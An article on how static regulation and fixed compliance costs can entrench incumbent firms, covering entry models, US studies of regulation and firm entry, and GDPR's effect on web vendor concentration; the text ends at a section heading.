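# Static Regulation and Incumbent Advantage in Technology Markets

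## What static regulation is and what lock-in means

Static regulation means rules that stay fixed, or change only through slow legislation, while the technology they govern keeps changing. Economists and lawyers disagree about how these rules affect competition. Some think they protect existing companies, which adjusted to the rules long ago. Others think stable rules help newcomers, who can plan a product and raise money only if they know what the law will require. This disagreement is old in medicine and telecommunications, and it now recurs in the debate over artificial intelligence laws.

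People who use the term "static regulation" mostly want to replace such rules. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC) is a Swiss-based body that studies how governments handle risk. Its 2018 conference report, *Planned Adaptive Regulation*, describes static regulation as "just a one-time decision" that may leave gaps in the control of risk and tie an industry to one technology. The alternative is adaptive regulation, meaning rules that include a way to revise them, such as a review date, an expiry date or a power for the regulator to update definitions. An earlier IRGC paper, *A short introduction to Planned Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2015), emphasizes planning because firms can still invest if they know in advance when a review will come.

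Many laws are partly static and partly adaptive. The European Commission can amend some annexes of the European Union's AI Act, but only new legislation can change the Act's definition of an AI system. Rules seem to change rarely. Government Executive's *Key Questions for Regulators in an Era of Fast Technological Change* (2018) cites a count by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that US agencies had never updated 68 per cent of the federal regulations in the 2017 code, though many of those may not have needed updating.

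### Incumbents, entrants and barriers

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is one that is trying to enter or has just entered. Entrants are often small, but a large search company that starts selling insurance is also an entrant, and it already has a big legal department. Studies that compare small firms with large ones are therefore an imperfect way to compare entrants with incumbents.

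Economists have never agreed on what counts as a barrier to entry. *Roundtable on Barriers to Entry* (2005), by the U.S. delegation to the OECD, sets out the two main definitions. Joe Bain, who coined the term in the 1950s, defined a barrier as anything that puts potential entrants at a disadvantage to established firms. George Stigler narrowed it to a cost that entrants must bear and established firms do not.

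Suppose a licence costs €2 million. The incumbent paid ten years ago and has earned the money back, while the entrant must pay before making any sales. There is no barrier by Stigler's test, since both firms pay, but there may well be one by Bain's. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, distinguish the two ideas: an "economic" barrier is a cost that incumbents "do not or have not had to incur", and an "antitrust" barrier is a cost that delays entry. The licence is an antitrust barrier if it delays the entrant. It is also an economic barrier if the law exempts firms already on the market, a practice called grandfathering. Arguments about regulation generally need the wider sense of a barrier, which business people call a moat. In this sense, a barrier is a cost or prohibition that a new firm faces and that established firms do not face or have already met.

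A rule can burden newcomers without mentioning them. The U.S. delegation cites state proposals to require that lawyers supervise the closing of house sales. The requirement would apply to everyone, but it would shut out cheaper lay providers, who never appear in court and have no other use for a lawyer's training.

### Lock-in, entrenchment and capture

Regulatory lock-in occurs when a rule persists, and holds a technology or market structure in place, because firms and officials have invested in complying with it. *In House Regulators*, an essay built on case studies, gives a reason to expect this. Modern regulation leads companies to hire compliance staff and set up departments around them, and the essay hypothesizes that these structures will outlive the rules that created them. If so, repeal would save a company with such a department less than the rule's cost on paper suggests.

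This kind of lock-in need not favour the incumbent. *Regulation as a Source of Collective Inertia in Technology Emergence* (2020), a study of financial technology, proposes that rigid regulation locks established firms into a path of compliance and keeps them from engaging with new technologies. An entrant could benefit from that.

Customer lock-in arises from switching costs, the expense and trouble of moving to another supplier, rather than from a rule. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, reports that businesses building on large AI models complain of this kind of lock-in. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) bases its account of lock-in in AI on the same economics. If the legislature repealed the rule, a customer who had built software around one supplier's model would still face the same cost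 of moving. In practice, the effects of the rule and of switching costs can add up. McAfee and Mialon argue that economies of scale deter entry only where switching costs are high, and the same reasoning suggests that a given compliance cost will harm entrants more in a market where customers rarely move.

Entrenchment, the protection of incumbents by a rule, also differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interests. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the legal scholar Sidney Shapiro's definition, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt the policies that regulated firms favour. Stigler based his theory of regulation on the industry's own demand for it. Entrenchment does not require that demand, and R Street Institute's *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent* describes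 how it can happen by accident. Compliance creates fixed costs, which do not grow with a firm's output, and these can drive out small competitors whatever lawmakers intended. Evidence that a law helped incumbents therefore does not show that they asked for it.

### Four ways in which rules differ

Whether a rule can be revised is only one of the features that matter to a newcomer. A legislature can leave a law open-ended, set a review date, or add a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless lawmakers renew it. Revision also creates work, since somebody at each firm has to follow the changes.

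Rules also differ in whether they specify a technology or an outcome. One law might require banks to identify customers by a code sent to their phones, while another might set a maximum fraud rate and let banks choose the method. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law review article, argues that tailoring rules to a technology makes the law less adaptable and less coherent, and that premature regulation may lock in early designs. However, *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which covers the most advanced AI systems, notes that specific rules give more legal certainty and make compliance easier to check, while broad principles encourage firms to find new ways to comply. An entrant with no lawyers may want the certainty of specific rules but also the freedom of broad principles, because its product is a new way to comply.

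Regulation can apply before a product is sold, as when a drug company needs approval, or after harm occurs, as when a ladder maker pays damages for a ladder that collapses. Requiring approval means the entrant must pay for it before earning any revenue, and it can give incumbents a chance to object. In some US states, a health care provider must prove an unmet need before it may open, and the U.S. delegation to the OECD reports that existing providers have in some cases used this procedure to hold off competitors for decades. Liability lets the entrant start without approval, but with a risk whose cost it may be unable to estimate. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that the choice between the two approaches should depend on who has the relevant information.

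Finally, a rule can be uniform or graded by firm size. The AI Act, for instance, requires less documentation from small and medium-sized companies. Grading reduces the cost of compliance for small firms, but a company that grows past the size limit takes on the full cost at once.

A regulation can have any combination of these features, which is one reason to be wary of general judgments about regulation. *Designing Innovation Friendly Regulation* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, finds in the economic literature that well-designed regulation aimed at a real market failure can increase competition, while poorly designed regulation can raise barriers and entrench incumbents.

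### The entrenchment argument and its rival

The case against static regulation is a chain, and each link can fail separately:

1. A rule imposes a cost, or sets up a gate that a firm must pass before it can sell.
2. Entrants bear more of the burden than incumbents, relative to their sales or their funds.
3. Fewer firms enter.
4. The rule persists, because those who have adjusted to it have little reason to change it.
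5. The technology moves on, and the rule fits new products worse than the ones its drafters had in mind.

Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the US Federal Trade Commission, argues in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance* (2026) that large companies can meet audit, reporting and licensing requirements far more easily than start-ups can, so rules written against the largest technology companies may become "a moat around Big Tech". Abbott also argues that rigid rules based on the internet businesses of the early 1990s might have stifled what came later. The essay's figures, such as a fall of more than 280-fold in the cost of running a model at roughly the level of GPT-3.5 between November 2022 and October 2024, support a separate claim that incumbents' stocks of data do not keep rivals out. For the effect of regulation, Abbott relies on reasoning and the counterfactual about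 the 1990s.

Chilson (2025) made a similar case in testimony to a US House subcommittee, asking lawmakers to remove old regulatory barriers as well as resist new ones. Axios (2026) reported on a New York roundtable, sponsored by an industry group called the American Innovators Network, where guests also warned that flawed AI rules could hand the industry to its dominant companies.

Critics think this argument serves to block regulation altogether. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles on AI policy, 75 from Reuters and 25 that researchers had shared in a private forum. The most common narrative, found in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Their list of capture mechanisms includes enlisting small companies to oppose a policy. They acknowledge that the study is descriptive, and the coding involved a good deal of judgement. Before they conferred, the two coders of each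 article had picked exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles. The study shows that the argument is common and can be useful to large firms, but not whether it is true.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, noted that AI companies described themselves as in favour of regulation in 2023, but a year later much of the industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have placed documentation and review duties on the largest developers. This opposition is evidence against the view that large companies always welcome rules as protection from competitors, though a firm can sensibly oppose a rule that costs it money even if the rule would hurt its rivals more. *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends equal suspicion of companies that ask for regulation and companies that oppose it, which seems about right.

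One argument for stable regulation is that entrants need to plan. Frazier's *Clear Rules, Bold Innovation* (2025) criticizes the Federal Trade Commission for taking down online guidance on chatbots and children's data, and suggests that investors may now hesitate to back start-ups in those areas. Executive orders offer little more stability, because the next president can revoke them. Someone who commits hundreds of millions of dollars wants a law that outlasts a presidential term. Economists formalize this in the theory of investment under uncertainty, where an unsettled future makes it worth waiting to invest. Frazier proposes durable laws that set performance standards without fixing the technical details.

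### Two claims in one

Abbott and Frazier both say that complicated rules burden small firms most, and Frazier gives the patchwork of state AI laws as an example. But Abbott fears that early rules will preserve early mistakes, while Frazier fears that constantly changing rules will deter investors.

The entrenchment argument thus contains two claims. The *burden claim* is that regulation burdens entrants more than incumbents. The *fixity claim* is that leaving a rule unchanged widens this gap. Let *G*(*t*) be an entrant's burden minus an incumbent's, *t* years after a rule takes effect, if the rule stays unchanged. Let *R*(*t*) be the same gap if the regulator keeps revising the rule to suit the technology. The burden claim is then that *G*(*t*) > 0, and the fixity claim is that *G*(*t*) − *R*(*t*) > 0 and that this difference grows as the technology changes.

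Evidence for the burden claim does not establish the fixity claim, or vice versa. If entry falls by a fifth in the year after a new law, that supports the burden claim, but the law is too new for its age to explain the fall. *G* may even shrink under a fixed rule, as courts settle the meaning of doubtful words and consultants sell ready-made compliance packages. Revision may raise *R*, because small firms have to consult their lawyers again after every amendment. Conversely, a rule can treat all firms alike for years and become a barrier only when somebody invents a product that it does not allow. Researchers have much more evidence on the burden claim than on the fixity claim, and writers on both sides often treat evidence on one as if it settled the other.

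### How researchers measure the effects

The most direct measures are entry and exit rates, which are the number of firms that join or leave a market in a year divided by the number there at the start. They require a register of firms, and they count a start-up that soon fails the same as one that grows very large.

The standard measure of market concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold a market, is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which produce an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

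A rise in the index does not by itself show harm. Suppose a new law drives one of the two smaller firms out of that market, and the other three divide its customers in proportion to their size. The shares become 37.5, 37.5 and 25, and the HHI rises to about 3,438. If instead all four firms stay, but one brings out a much better product and the shares become 50, 25, 15 and 10, the HHI rises to 3,450. The two values are nearly equal, although customers lost a supplier in the first case and gained a better product in the second. Truth on the Market's *What Is a Barrier to Entry?* (2023) argues more generally that industries with vigorous competition are sometimes more concentrated than less competitive ones. The index also does not account for firms that never entered the market. If a law discourages every potential entrant but does not change the four incumbents' shares, the HHI stays at 2,600.

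A market can change after a law for reasons unrelated to the law, so researchers compare it with a control group that the law did not affect. For example, if the number of firms entering a market each year falls from 100 to 80 after a law, while the number in a similar market abroad falls from 100 to 90, the estimated effect is (80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10, half of the raw fall. This method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that both markets would have changed by the same amount without the law. It also assumes that the law did not affect the control group, which is doubtful when international companies apply one country's rules everywhere.

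The fixity claim poses a further difficulty because the comparison needs a moment when something changed, and the only such moment for a static rule is the day it took effect. To measure the effect of the rule's age, a researcher has to find two places that adopted similar rules, where one later revised its rule and the other did not.

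## How fixed compliance costs keep smaller firms out

Some of the cost of obeying a rule grows with a firm's output, like the price of a safety part required in every car. The rest is fixed, such as the cost of legal advice on a new statute or of a reporting system. The R Street Institute gives the example of a $2 million burden, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion and 20 per cent for a start-up with sales of $10 million. If both companies made a profit of 10 per cent of sales before the rule, the large company's profit would fall from $100 million to $98 million, while the start-up's $1 million profit would become a $1 million loss.

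A fixed compliance cost keeps out only firms that expect to earn less than the cost. If compliance costs $2 million, a start-up that expects to earn $5 million before paying it would still enter. How much a higher cost reduces entry therefore depends on how many firms expect profits between the old cost and the new one.

Uncertainty raises the cost of compliance for newcomers. Suppose compliance costs each firm $2 million, and start-ups must pay it before they know whether they will succeed. If one in four succeeds, investors spend $8 million on compliance for every success, while an established firm with a proven product spends $2 million. This disadvantage comes from being new rather than small, so comparisons of small and large firms do not capture it.

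### A model of entry

Economists often analyse markets with few sellers using the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce. Suppose the price is *P* = 120 − *Q*, where *Q* is the total output of all firms, and each unit costs 20 to make. A firm that sells *q* units earns (100 − *Q*)*q* before fixed costs. If it takes the other firms' output as given, its best choice is *q* = 100 − *Q*. With *n* identical firms, *Q* = *nq*, so each sells 100/(*n* + 1) units. The margin on each unit is also 100/(*n* + 1), so each firm earns (100/(*n* + 1))² before fixed costs.

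If the fixed cost of running a firm is 100 a year, the market supports nine firms. Each sells 10 units at a price of 30 and earns 100, which just covers the fixed cost. A tenth firm would lower each firm's earnings to about 83, so it stays out.

Now a law requires every firm to spend another 300 a year on compliance. Only four firms can cover the total fixed costs of 400, and the other five leave. The HHI rises from about 1,111 to 2,500 and the price from 30 to 40. The four survivors each sell twice as much as before at a higher margin, but the extra 300 in costs leaves them with no extra profit, and customers bear the cost through the higher price.

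Suppose instead that the law takes effect when the market is young and exempts the four firms already in it. Each earns 400, pays its running cost of 100 and keeps 300. A fifth firm would earn about 278 but would have to pay 400, the running cost plus 300 for compliance, so it stays out. Without the law, it would have entered and four more firms would have followed, until no profit was left. In this extreme case of grandfathering, no firm in the market pays to comply, and the law's only effect is to protect the four firms from competition.

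| Compliance cost | Firms | Price | HHI | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 30 | 1,111 | 0 |
| 300 for every firm | 4 | 40 | 2,500 | 0 |
| 200 for every firm | 4 | 40 | 2,500 | 100 |
| 300, with four existing firms exempt | 4 | 40 | 2,500 | 300 |

Firms in this example pay the 300 every year. A one-off cost protects incumbents less. If the fifth firm paid 300 once for a certificate that never expired, it could expect 278 a year against running costs of 100 and would earn back the 300 in its second year, though it would still need to borrow the money first.

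In such models, uniform costs reduce the number of firms, but incumbents usually profit only when the burden is unequal. The table's third row is an exception, because a market cannot hold a fraction of a firm. With a compliance cost of 200, each firm must earn 300 to cover its fixed costs. A fifth firm would earn 278, so it stays out, and the four firms in the market keep 100 each. They could keep at most about 122 under any uniform cost, because a fifth firm can break even once each firm's fixed costs fall to 278. An exemption from the 300 would be worth much more to them.

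The exception matters more in markets with room for very few firms. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) proves that, in a wide range of models, a firm can gain by raising every firm's fixed costs, including its own. The proof relies on each additional rival reducing a firm's earnings by less than the one before, so the gain from losing one more rival exceeds the increase in cost needed to drive it out. In the example above, a total fixed cost just over 1,111 would leave a single firm with a profit of almost 1,389. A firm that could set the cost would raise it to that level, and the paper shows that this can be profitable even if the firm is somewhat less efficient than the rival it removes.

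Hviid and Olczak's result depends on the survival of the firm that raised the costs. When all firms are alike, their model does not determine which ones leave. They argue that rivals will expect the firm that raised the costs to stay, since it would otherwise have had no reason to raise them. That seems plausible when one firm sues another, but less so when a legislature imposes a cost on nine similar firms, any of which might be among the five that close.

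### Raising rivals' costs

The theory began with the economist Oliver Williamson's 1968 analysis of the Pennington case, an antitrust dispute over an industry-wide wage contract in American mining. The largest mining companies relied heavily on machinery, while their smaller competitors relied on labour. A 10 per cent wage rise adds 6 per cent to the costs of a mine that spends 60 per cent of its budget on labour, but only 3 per cent to the costs of one that spends 30 per cent. The large companies could therefore gain from a contract that made them pay higher wages, because it raised their competitors' costs more.

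*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) developed a general theory of how a firm can gain when its rivals' costs rise. In the model, many small rivals supply part of the market and one dominant firm supplies the rest. If the rivals' costs rise, they supply less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if that price increase is larger than the increase in its own average cost.

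The size of the shift depends on how customers and rivals respond to prices. Let *s* be the dominant firm's market share, *d* the percentage fall in demand when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *r* the percentage rise in the rivals' supply. If a rule adds *m* to the rivals' cost of making one more unit, the price at which the dominant firm can sell its existing output rises by

*m* / (1 + *d* / ((1 − *s*)*r*)).

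If the dominant firm has 60 per cent of the market, *d* = 0.5 and *r* = 2, a rule that costs its rivals €10 a unit raises this price by about €6.15. The dominant firm gains if the rule adds less than that to its own cost per unit, and loses if the rule adds the full €10. The gain is smaller when customers are more willing to do without the product.

The theory also explains how a rule that applies to everyone can impose an unequal burden. Salop and Scheffman point out that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing, for instance because its products already meet the standard. They add that even a rule that raises all firms' costs equally can increase the industry's total profit if barriers already limit entry, demand responds little to price, and the rule raises marginal cost by more than average cost.

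The theory predicts that large firms will sometimes support costly rules. In more than 20,000 lobbying reports, larger firms were significantly more likely than smaller ones to back tougher rules that impose fixed costs, according to research summarized in ProMarket, a University of Chicago economics publication. The researchers cite Philip Morris, which could absorb the testing and reporting costs of a 2009 US tobacco law far more easily than sellers of discount brands could. Such evidence shows which firms expect to gain from a rule, but not whether the rule kept any firms out.

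### Compliance costs by firm size

The best US measurements do not show that the smallest firms carry the heaviest burden. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates the share of each firm's wage bill that goes on compliance. It scores 19,636 job tasks by how far each involves complying with rules, then combines the scores with federal survey data on occupations and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. The average share was 1.3 per cent on the narrowest definition of compliance work and 3.3 per cent on the broadest, which includes work on taxes.

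Compliance spending as a share of wages rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms of about that size spend 47 per cent more by this measure than the smallest firms and 18 per cent more than the largest. The smallest firms therefore spend about a fifth less than the largest, the opposite of what fixed costs would be expected to produce.

Trebbi and colleagues examined three possible reasons for this pattern. The first is economies of scale. Large firms give compliance work to specialists, which helps explain why the share falls above 500 employees. The second is that many rules exempt small firms or require less of them, which helps explain why the share rises up to that point. To test this, they used changes in federal agencies' requirements, weighted by each firm's exposure to them. The third possible reason is that agencies enforce the rules less strictly against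 small firms, but they found no evidence that this mattered.

Small firms do seem to spend less on compliance, even allowing for employees who do compliance work alongside other jobs. The researchers examined 14 million job advertisements and found that, for the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for more compliance skills than small or large ones did.

The study is less informative about entry. It covers only existing firms, not those that the cost deterred. The estimates also leave out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which probably matters most to an entrant. They exclude payments to outside lawyers and consultants too. Trebbi and colleagues argue that this second omission is minor, citing industry surveys in which outside advisers accounted for 2.8 per cent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 per cent in manufacturing. But a start-up with no legal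 department presumably buys much more of its advice from outside.

The results suggest a problem for entrants that succeed. A growing firm loses its exemptions before it gains the economies of scale of the largest companies. Its relative burden is heaviest at around 500 employees, which may be just when it is starting to compete seriously with incumbents.

### Regulation and the number of new firms

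Most studies of firm entry have used RegData, a database from the market-oriented Mercatus Center at George Mason University. RegData uses software to count words such as "shall" and "must" in US federal regulations and to estimate how much each part of the text applies to each industry.

In *Regulating Away Competition*, a 2015 working paper published in a journal in 2017, Bailey and Thomas compared RegData's counts with the number of new firms in 215 industries from 1998 to 2011. They controlled for permanent differences between industries and for events that affected the whole economy in a given year. A 10 per cent rise in an industry's regulation was associated with a small drop, 0.5 per cent, in the number of new firms. Federal regulation grew by 24 per cent over the period, which they estimate reduced the number of new firms in the average industry by about 30 a year, out of roughly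 2,500.

Bailey and Thomas also concluded that large firms cope better with regulation, but their evidence for this is weak. They found a statistically significant fall in births only among small firms, yet the estimated fall was bigger for large firms, at 0.6 per cent against 0.4 per cent, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Their evidence that incumbents benefit is a little stronger. A 10 per cent rise in regulation was associated with 0.9 per cent fewer closures of large firms, though this result was only marginally significant.

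Bailey and Thomas found that changes in regulation helped to predict later changes in firm births, but births did not predict regulation. This makes it less likely that a shortage of new firms leads to more regulation. A common cause could still explain both, such as a scandal that leads to new rules for an industry and scares away its investors.

In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship* (2017), the economists Nathan Goldschlag and Alex Tabarrok used data very similar to Bailey and Thomas's but found no significant link between regulation and start-ups. Chambers, McLaughlin and Sherouse, in *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Dynamism* (2020), attributed the disagreement to how the two studies measured entry. Bailey and Thomas used the logarithm of the number of new firms, which assumes that more regulation deters the same proportion of entrants in every industry.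 Goldschlag and Tabarrok divided the number of new establishments by the number of existing ones, which assumes that more regulation lowers the start-up rate by the same number of percentage points in every industry. A fall of two points would halve entry in an industry with a start-up rate of 4 per cent, but reduce it by only a fifth where the rate is 10 per cent.

Chambers and colleagues find the first assumption more reasonable, and report that the start-up rate does fall as regulation increases once the effect is allowed to vary between industries and over time. McLaughlin helped create RegData, so he is not a neutral judge of the dispute, but the explanation is convincing. It also means the finding is fragile, because a defensible change in how one measures entry can make it disappear. *Regulation, entrepreneurship, and firm size* (Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, 2022) later found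 that 10 per cent more regulation was associated with 0.5 per cent fewer firms of every size, but that employment fell only in small firms.

The word counts may be unreliable. Trebbi and colleagues checked RegData against known changes in the law for four industries, and it clearly registered only the change for hospitals. It missed new rules for credit cards and medicines. After Congress exempted oil and gas facilities from environmental rules in 2005, the count for that industry rose, presumably because writing the exemption added words. Errors like these usually make a real effect look smaller than it is, but they could also make an effect appear where there is none.

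Gutiérrez and Philippon (2019), in *The Failure of Free Entry*, examined why new firms in the United States stopped favoring industries with a high Tobin's *Q*, which compares a firm's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. A high *Q* suggests profits that should attract new firms. The number of firms used to grow faster in industries with a higher *Q*, with an elasticity of about 0.4, but in the early 2000s the elasticity fell to nearly zero. The 2008 recession came too late to explain the fall. A shortage of entrepreneurs does not explain it either, because those who remained should still have preferred the most profitable industries. Gutiérrez and Philippon also found little increase in economies of scale.

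They then compared small and large firms within the same industry, which removes the effect of any change that affected both equally. A doubling of regulation, again measured with RegData, was associated with annual growth in the number of small firms about 2.5 per cent lower than for large firms. The effect was insignificant when they pooled all firms, and they suggest that this is why earlier studies disagreed. The comparison cannot remove the effect of changes that favour large firms, such as software that is worthwhile only at large scale, although they did control for their estimates of returns to scale.

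Gutiérrez and Philippon also tested whether incumbents profit from regulation. For each year, they identified the industry with the largest increase in regulation and tracked the profit margins of its listed companies. From the 1970s to the 1990s, margins hardly changed after such an increase. In the most recent decade, margins rose by about four percentage points, compared with an average of 13 per cent. The earlier result resembles the uniform-cost case in the entry model, and the later one resembles the exemption case. They think that lobbying has made rules more favourable to large firms. But the test covers only about ten cases per decade, and those industries may have become more profitable for other reasons. A broader definition of a large increase, which covered one or two industries a year, gave the same pattern.

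Singla's *Regulatory Costs and Market Power* (2023) used machine learning rather than word counts to extract compliance costs from regulatory documents for 1970 to 2018. When these costs rose, sales, employment and profitability fell at small firms and rose at large ones. In a blog post of the same name, James Bailey described Singla's paper as a much better version of what he and Thomas had tried to do. The results fit a theory of raising rivals' costs better than one in which all firms pay the same charge.

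These studies all measure the amount or cost of regulation, and none separates old rules from recent ones. They are therefore evidence about the burden of regulation, but not about the effect of leaving rules unchanged.

### Software and AI tools

Software could reduce small firms' disadvantage by making fixed compliance work cheaper. Cambridge Judge Business School (2025) reported that small AI models specialized in regulatory text were more accurate than the best general model, at an eightieth of the cost. *Transforming AI from Generalist Tools to Specialised Teammates* describes experiments in which the specialized models cut the time people spent reviewing documents by about 40 per cent compared with manual review. To make a tool that small organizations could afford, Negi et al. (2026), in *ReCon*, ran freely available models on computers without graphics processors and got "reasonably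 acceptable agreement" when checking security policies against official standards.

These results cover single tasks, and evidence on whole compliance budgets is much weaker. Bloomberg Government's *AI Automation for Privacy Compliance Brings Set of Risks* (2025) reports that both large and small companies are turning to AI for privacy compliance. It quotes the head of one software vendor as saying that AI could let a company's staff do ten times the work, but vendors have an interest in making such claims. *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of anti-money-laundering software, cites several studies that promise savings and advises readers to treat that promise critically.

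Cheap tools can also give wrong answers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026) covers tools that help software developers work out what the European Union's AI Act requires of them. It warns that an early mistake can carry through into a product's documentation and safeguards. Start-ups without a lawyer have the most reason to rely on these tools and are the least likely to notice such a mistake.

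Even a large saving might not bring in new firms. In the entry model, a 40 per cent cut would reduce the uniform compliance cost from 300 to 180, and total fixed costs to 280. A fifth firm would earn only 278, too little to cover its fixed costs, so it would stay out, while each of the four incumbents would make a profit of 120. If the compliance cost fell by half, to 150, the fifth firm would enter and the price would drop from 40 to about 37.

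## What Europe's data protection law did to competition

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the best-measured case in a digital market because it is a single law with a known starting date, and outsiders can observe how websites responded to it. The American studies, by contrast, measured thousands of rules at once. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018. The law protects personal data, including the identifiers in cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. Firms outside Europe must also comply if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

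*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviewed the first five years of research on the law. Most of the economic studies found harm to firms, and small firms suffered more than large ones. Some expected harms did not appear. For example, websites did not seem to publish less.

### How a privacy law can favour large firms

The GDPR requires firms to audit how they use personal data, encrypt it, let people see or delete their data, and report breaches within 72 hours. Many firms also need a data protection officer. Part of the cost of complying is fixed, so it is a heavier burden for small firms. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) cites industry analyses that estimate the cost at $1.1 billion for 350 large British companies and $7.8 billion for 500 large American ones, or about $3 million and $16 million per company.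 Those figures cover only large companies, so they do not show how the burden varies with size.

The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €20 million for any company with annual revenue below €500 million, so a start-up with annual sales of €2 million could in theory owe ten times that amount. In practice, most of the 1,279 fines listed by a public tracker by September 2022 were for €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

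Liability can also push customers towards large suppliers. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising space, count visitors or host videos. Under the GDPR, a website's operator may be liable for what these vendors do with visitors' data. In 2019 the European Court of Justice held that the operator of a site with a Facebook "Like" button shared responsibility with Facebook for part of the data processing that followed. Operators therefore have reason to keep vendors with large legal departments and drop those they know little about. Small vendors could lose customers this way even if their own compliance cost nothing.

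Consent requirements may also favour large firms. In a 2015 model by the economists James Campbell, Avi Goldfarb and Catherine Tucker, firms must ask users for permission to use their data, and users find each request a nuisance. A firm that offers many services needs to ask only once for all of them, while a specialist's users face that nuisance for a single service.

Suppose four specialist firms each offer one service (news, maps, email or weather forecasts), and a user values each service at 4. A general firm offers all four, but the user values its versions at only 3 each. If no firm has to ask for consent, the user picks the specialists and gets 16 rather than 12. If every firm has to ask, and each request takes away 2 in time and irritation, the specialists are worth 16 − 8 = 8 and the general firm 12 − 2 = 10. The user then chooses the general firm, although each of its services is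 worse. Once the user has agreed to the general firm's terms, a new specialist's service is worth only 4 − 2 = 2, compared with 3 for the general firm's version.

Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker expected the harm to be worst for free services funded by advertising because, unlike a specialist that charges, they have no price to cut to make up for the nuisance to users.

### The first week

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) examined how websites chose their vendors in *Privacy & market concentration*. They listed the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, for a total of more than 27,000 sites without duplicates. They loaded each homepage up to 14 times between 23 May and 3 December 2018, using a connection that made the browser appear to be in France. When a browser loads a page, it also contacts the servers of the site's vendors, so software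 can record which vendors the site uses.

The average site used 14.5 vendors just before enforcement began and 12.4 a week later, a fall of 15 per cent. About three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline, which makes an unrelated cause unlikely. Use of advertising vendors fell the most, by 24 per cent.

Sites were more likely to keep the leading vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured market share by the number of websites that used each vendor. On this measure, the HHI rose 17 per cent for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25.3 per cent for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. These levels are far below the US threshold for a highly concentrated market, but they may understate concentration because a site can use several advertising vendors at once and the categories are broad. The study has no price data, so it cannot show whether the leading vendors charged more.

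Most of the increase came from Google and Facebook. Without them, the index would have fallen by 6 per cent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and dropped one, kept Google's 98.9 per cent of the time. Google's share of all the links between sites and vendors grew from 28.8 to 31.9 per cent. Both companies gained share in a shrinking market, but they still lost customers. The proportion of sites that used Facebook, for instance, fell from 49.8 to 45.0 per cent.

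Consent requests do not seem to explain the increase. The index rose by 25 points both among sites that used a privacy tool, such as a consent pop-up, and among sites that did not. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the websites' own choice of vendors drove concentration. The comparison is a weak test of the consent model, however, because few sites asked for consent as the law requires. Most sites that asked made it easier to accept than to refuse, and sites often loaded cookies before the visitor answered. The effect that Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker predicted could still appear if regulators enforced the consent rules strictly.

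### The rebound

By the end of 2018, the average site used as many vendors as before the law, and overall market concentration had returned to its earlier level.

| Vendor category | HHI before enforcement | Change after one week | Change by end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
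| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Among the large categories, only advertising ended the year more concentrated, at 6.3 per cent above its starting point. A few very small categories also ended more concentrated. People who cite the 17 per cent often leave out the rebound, although the abstract of the published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports both.

The law's effect may have persisted despite the rebound. The number of vendors per site had grown by about 6 per cent in the year before enforcement. At that rate, the average site would have had about 15 vendors by December 2018, but it had about 14.6. Johnson and colleagues had only one observation from before the law and no group of unaffected sites, so they trust their estimate for the first week more than the one for the end of the year.

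Weak enforcement may explain the rebound. Regulators criticized the industry's practices but fined no one in it until December 2020, and websites may have concluded they could safely return to their old vendors. The cuts lasted longest in advertising, which regulators had watched most closely. New consent software, which might have made sites feel safe enough to add vendors, explains less than 2 per cent of the rebound.

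The study also found that sites with a small European audience cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a mostly European one. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A site that earns a tenth of its revenue in Europe risks the same fine as an equally large site that earns all of it there. A foreign firm entering Europe would likewise risk a fine based partly on revenue it earns elsewhere, so the penalty may discourage entrants from abroad more than local ones.

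### Google's gain in a larger sample

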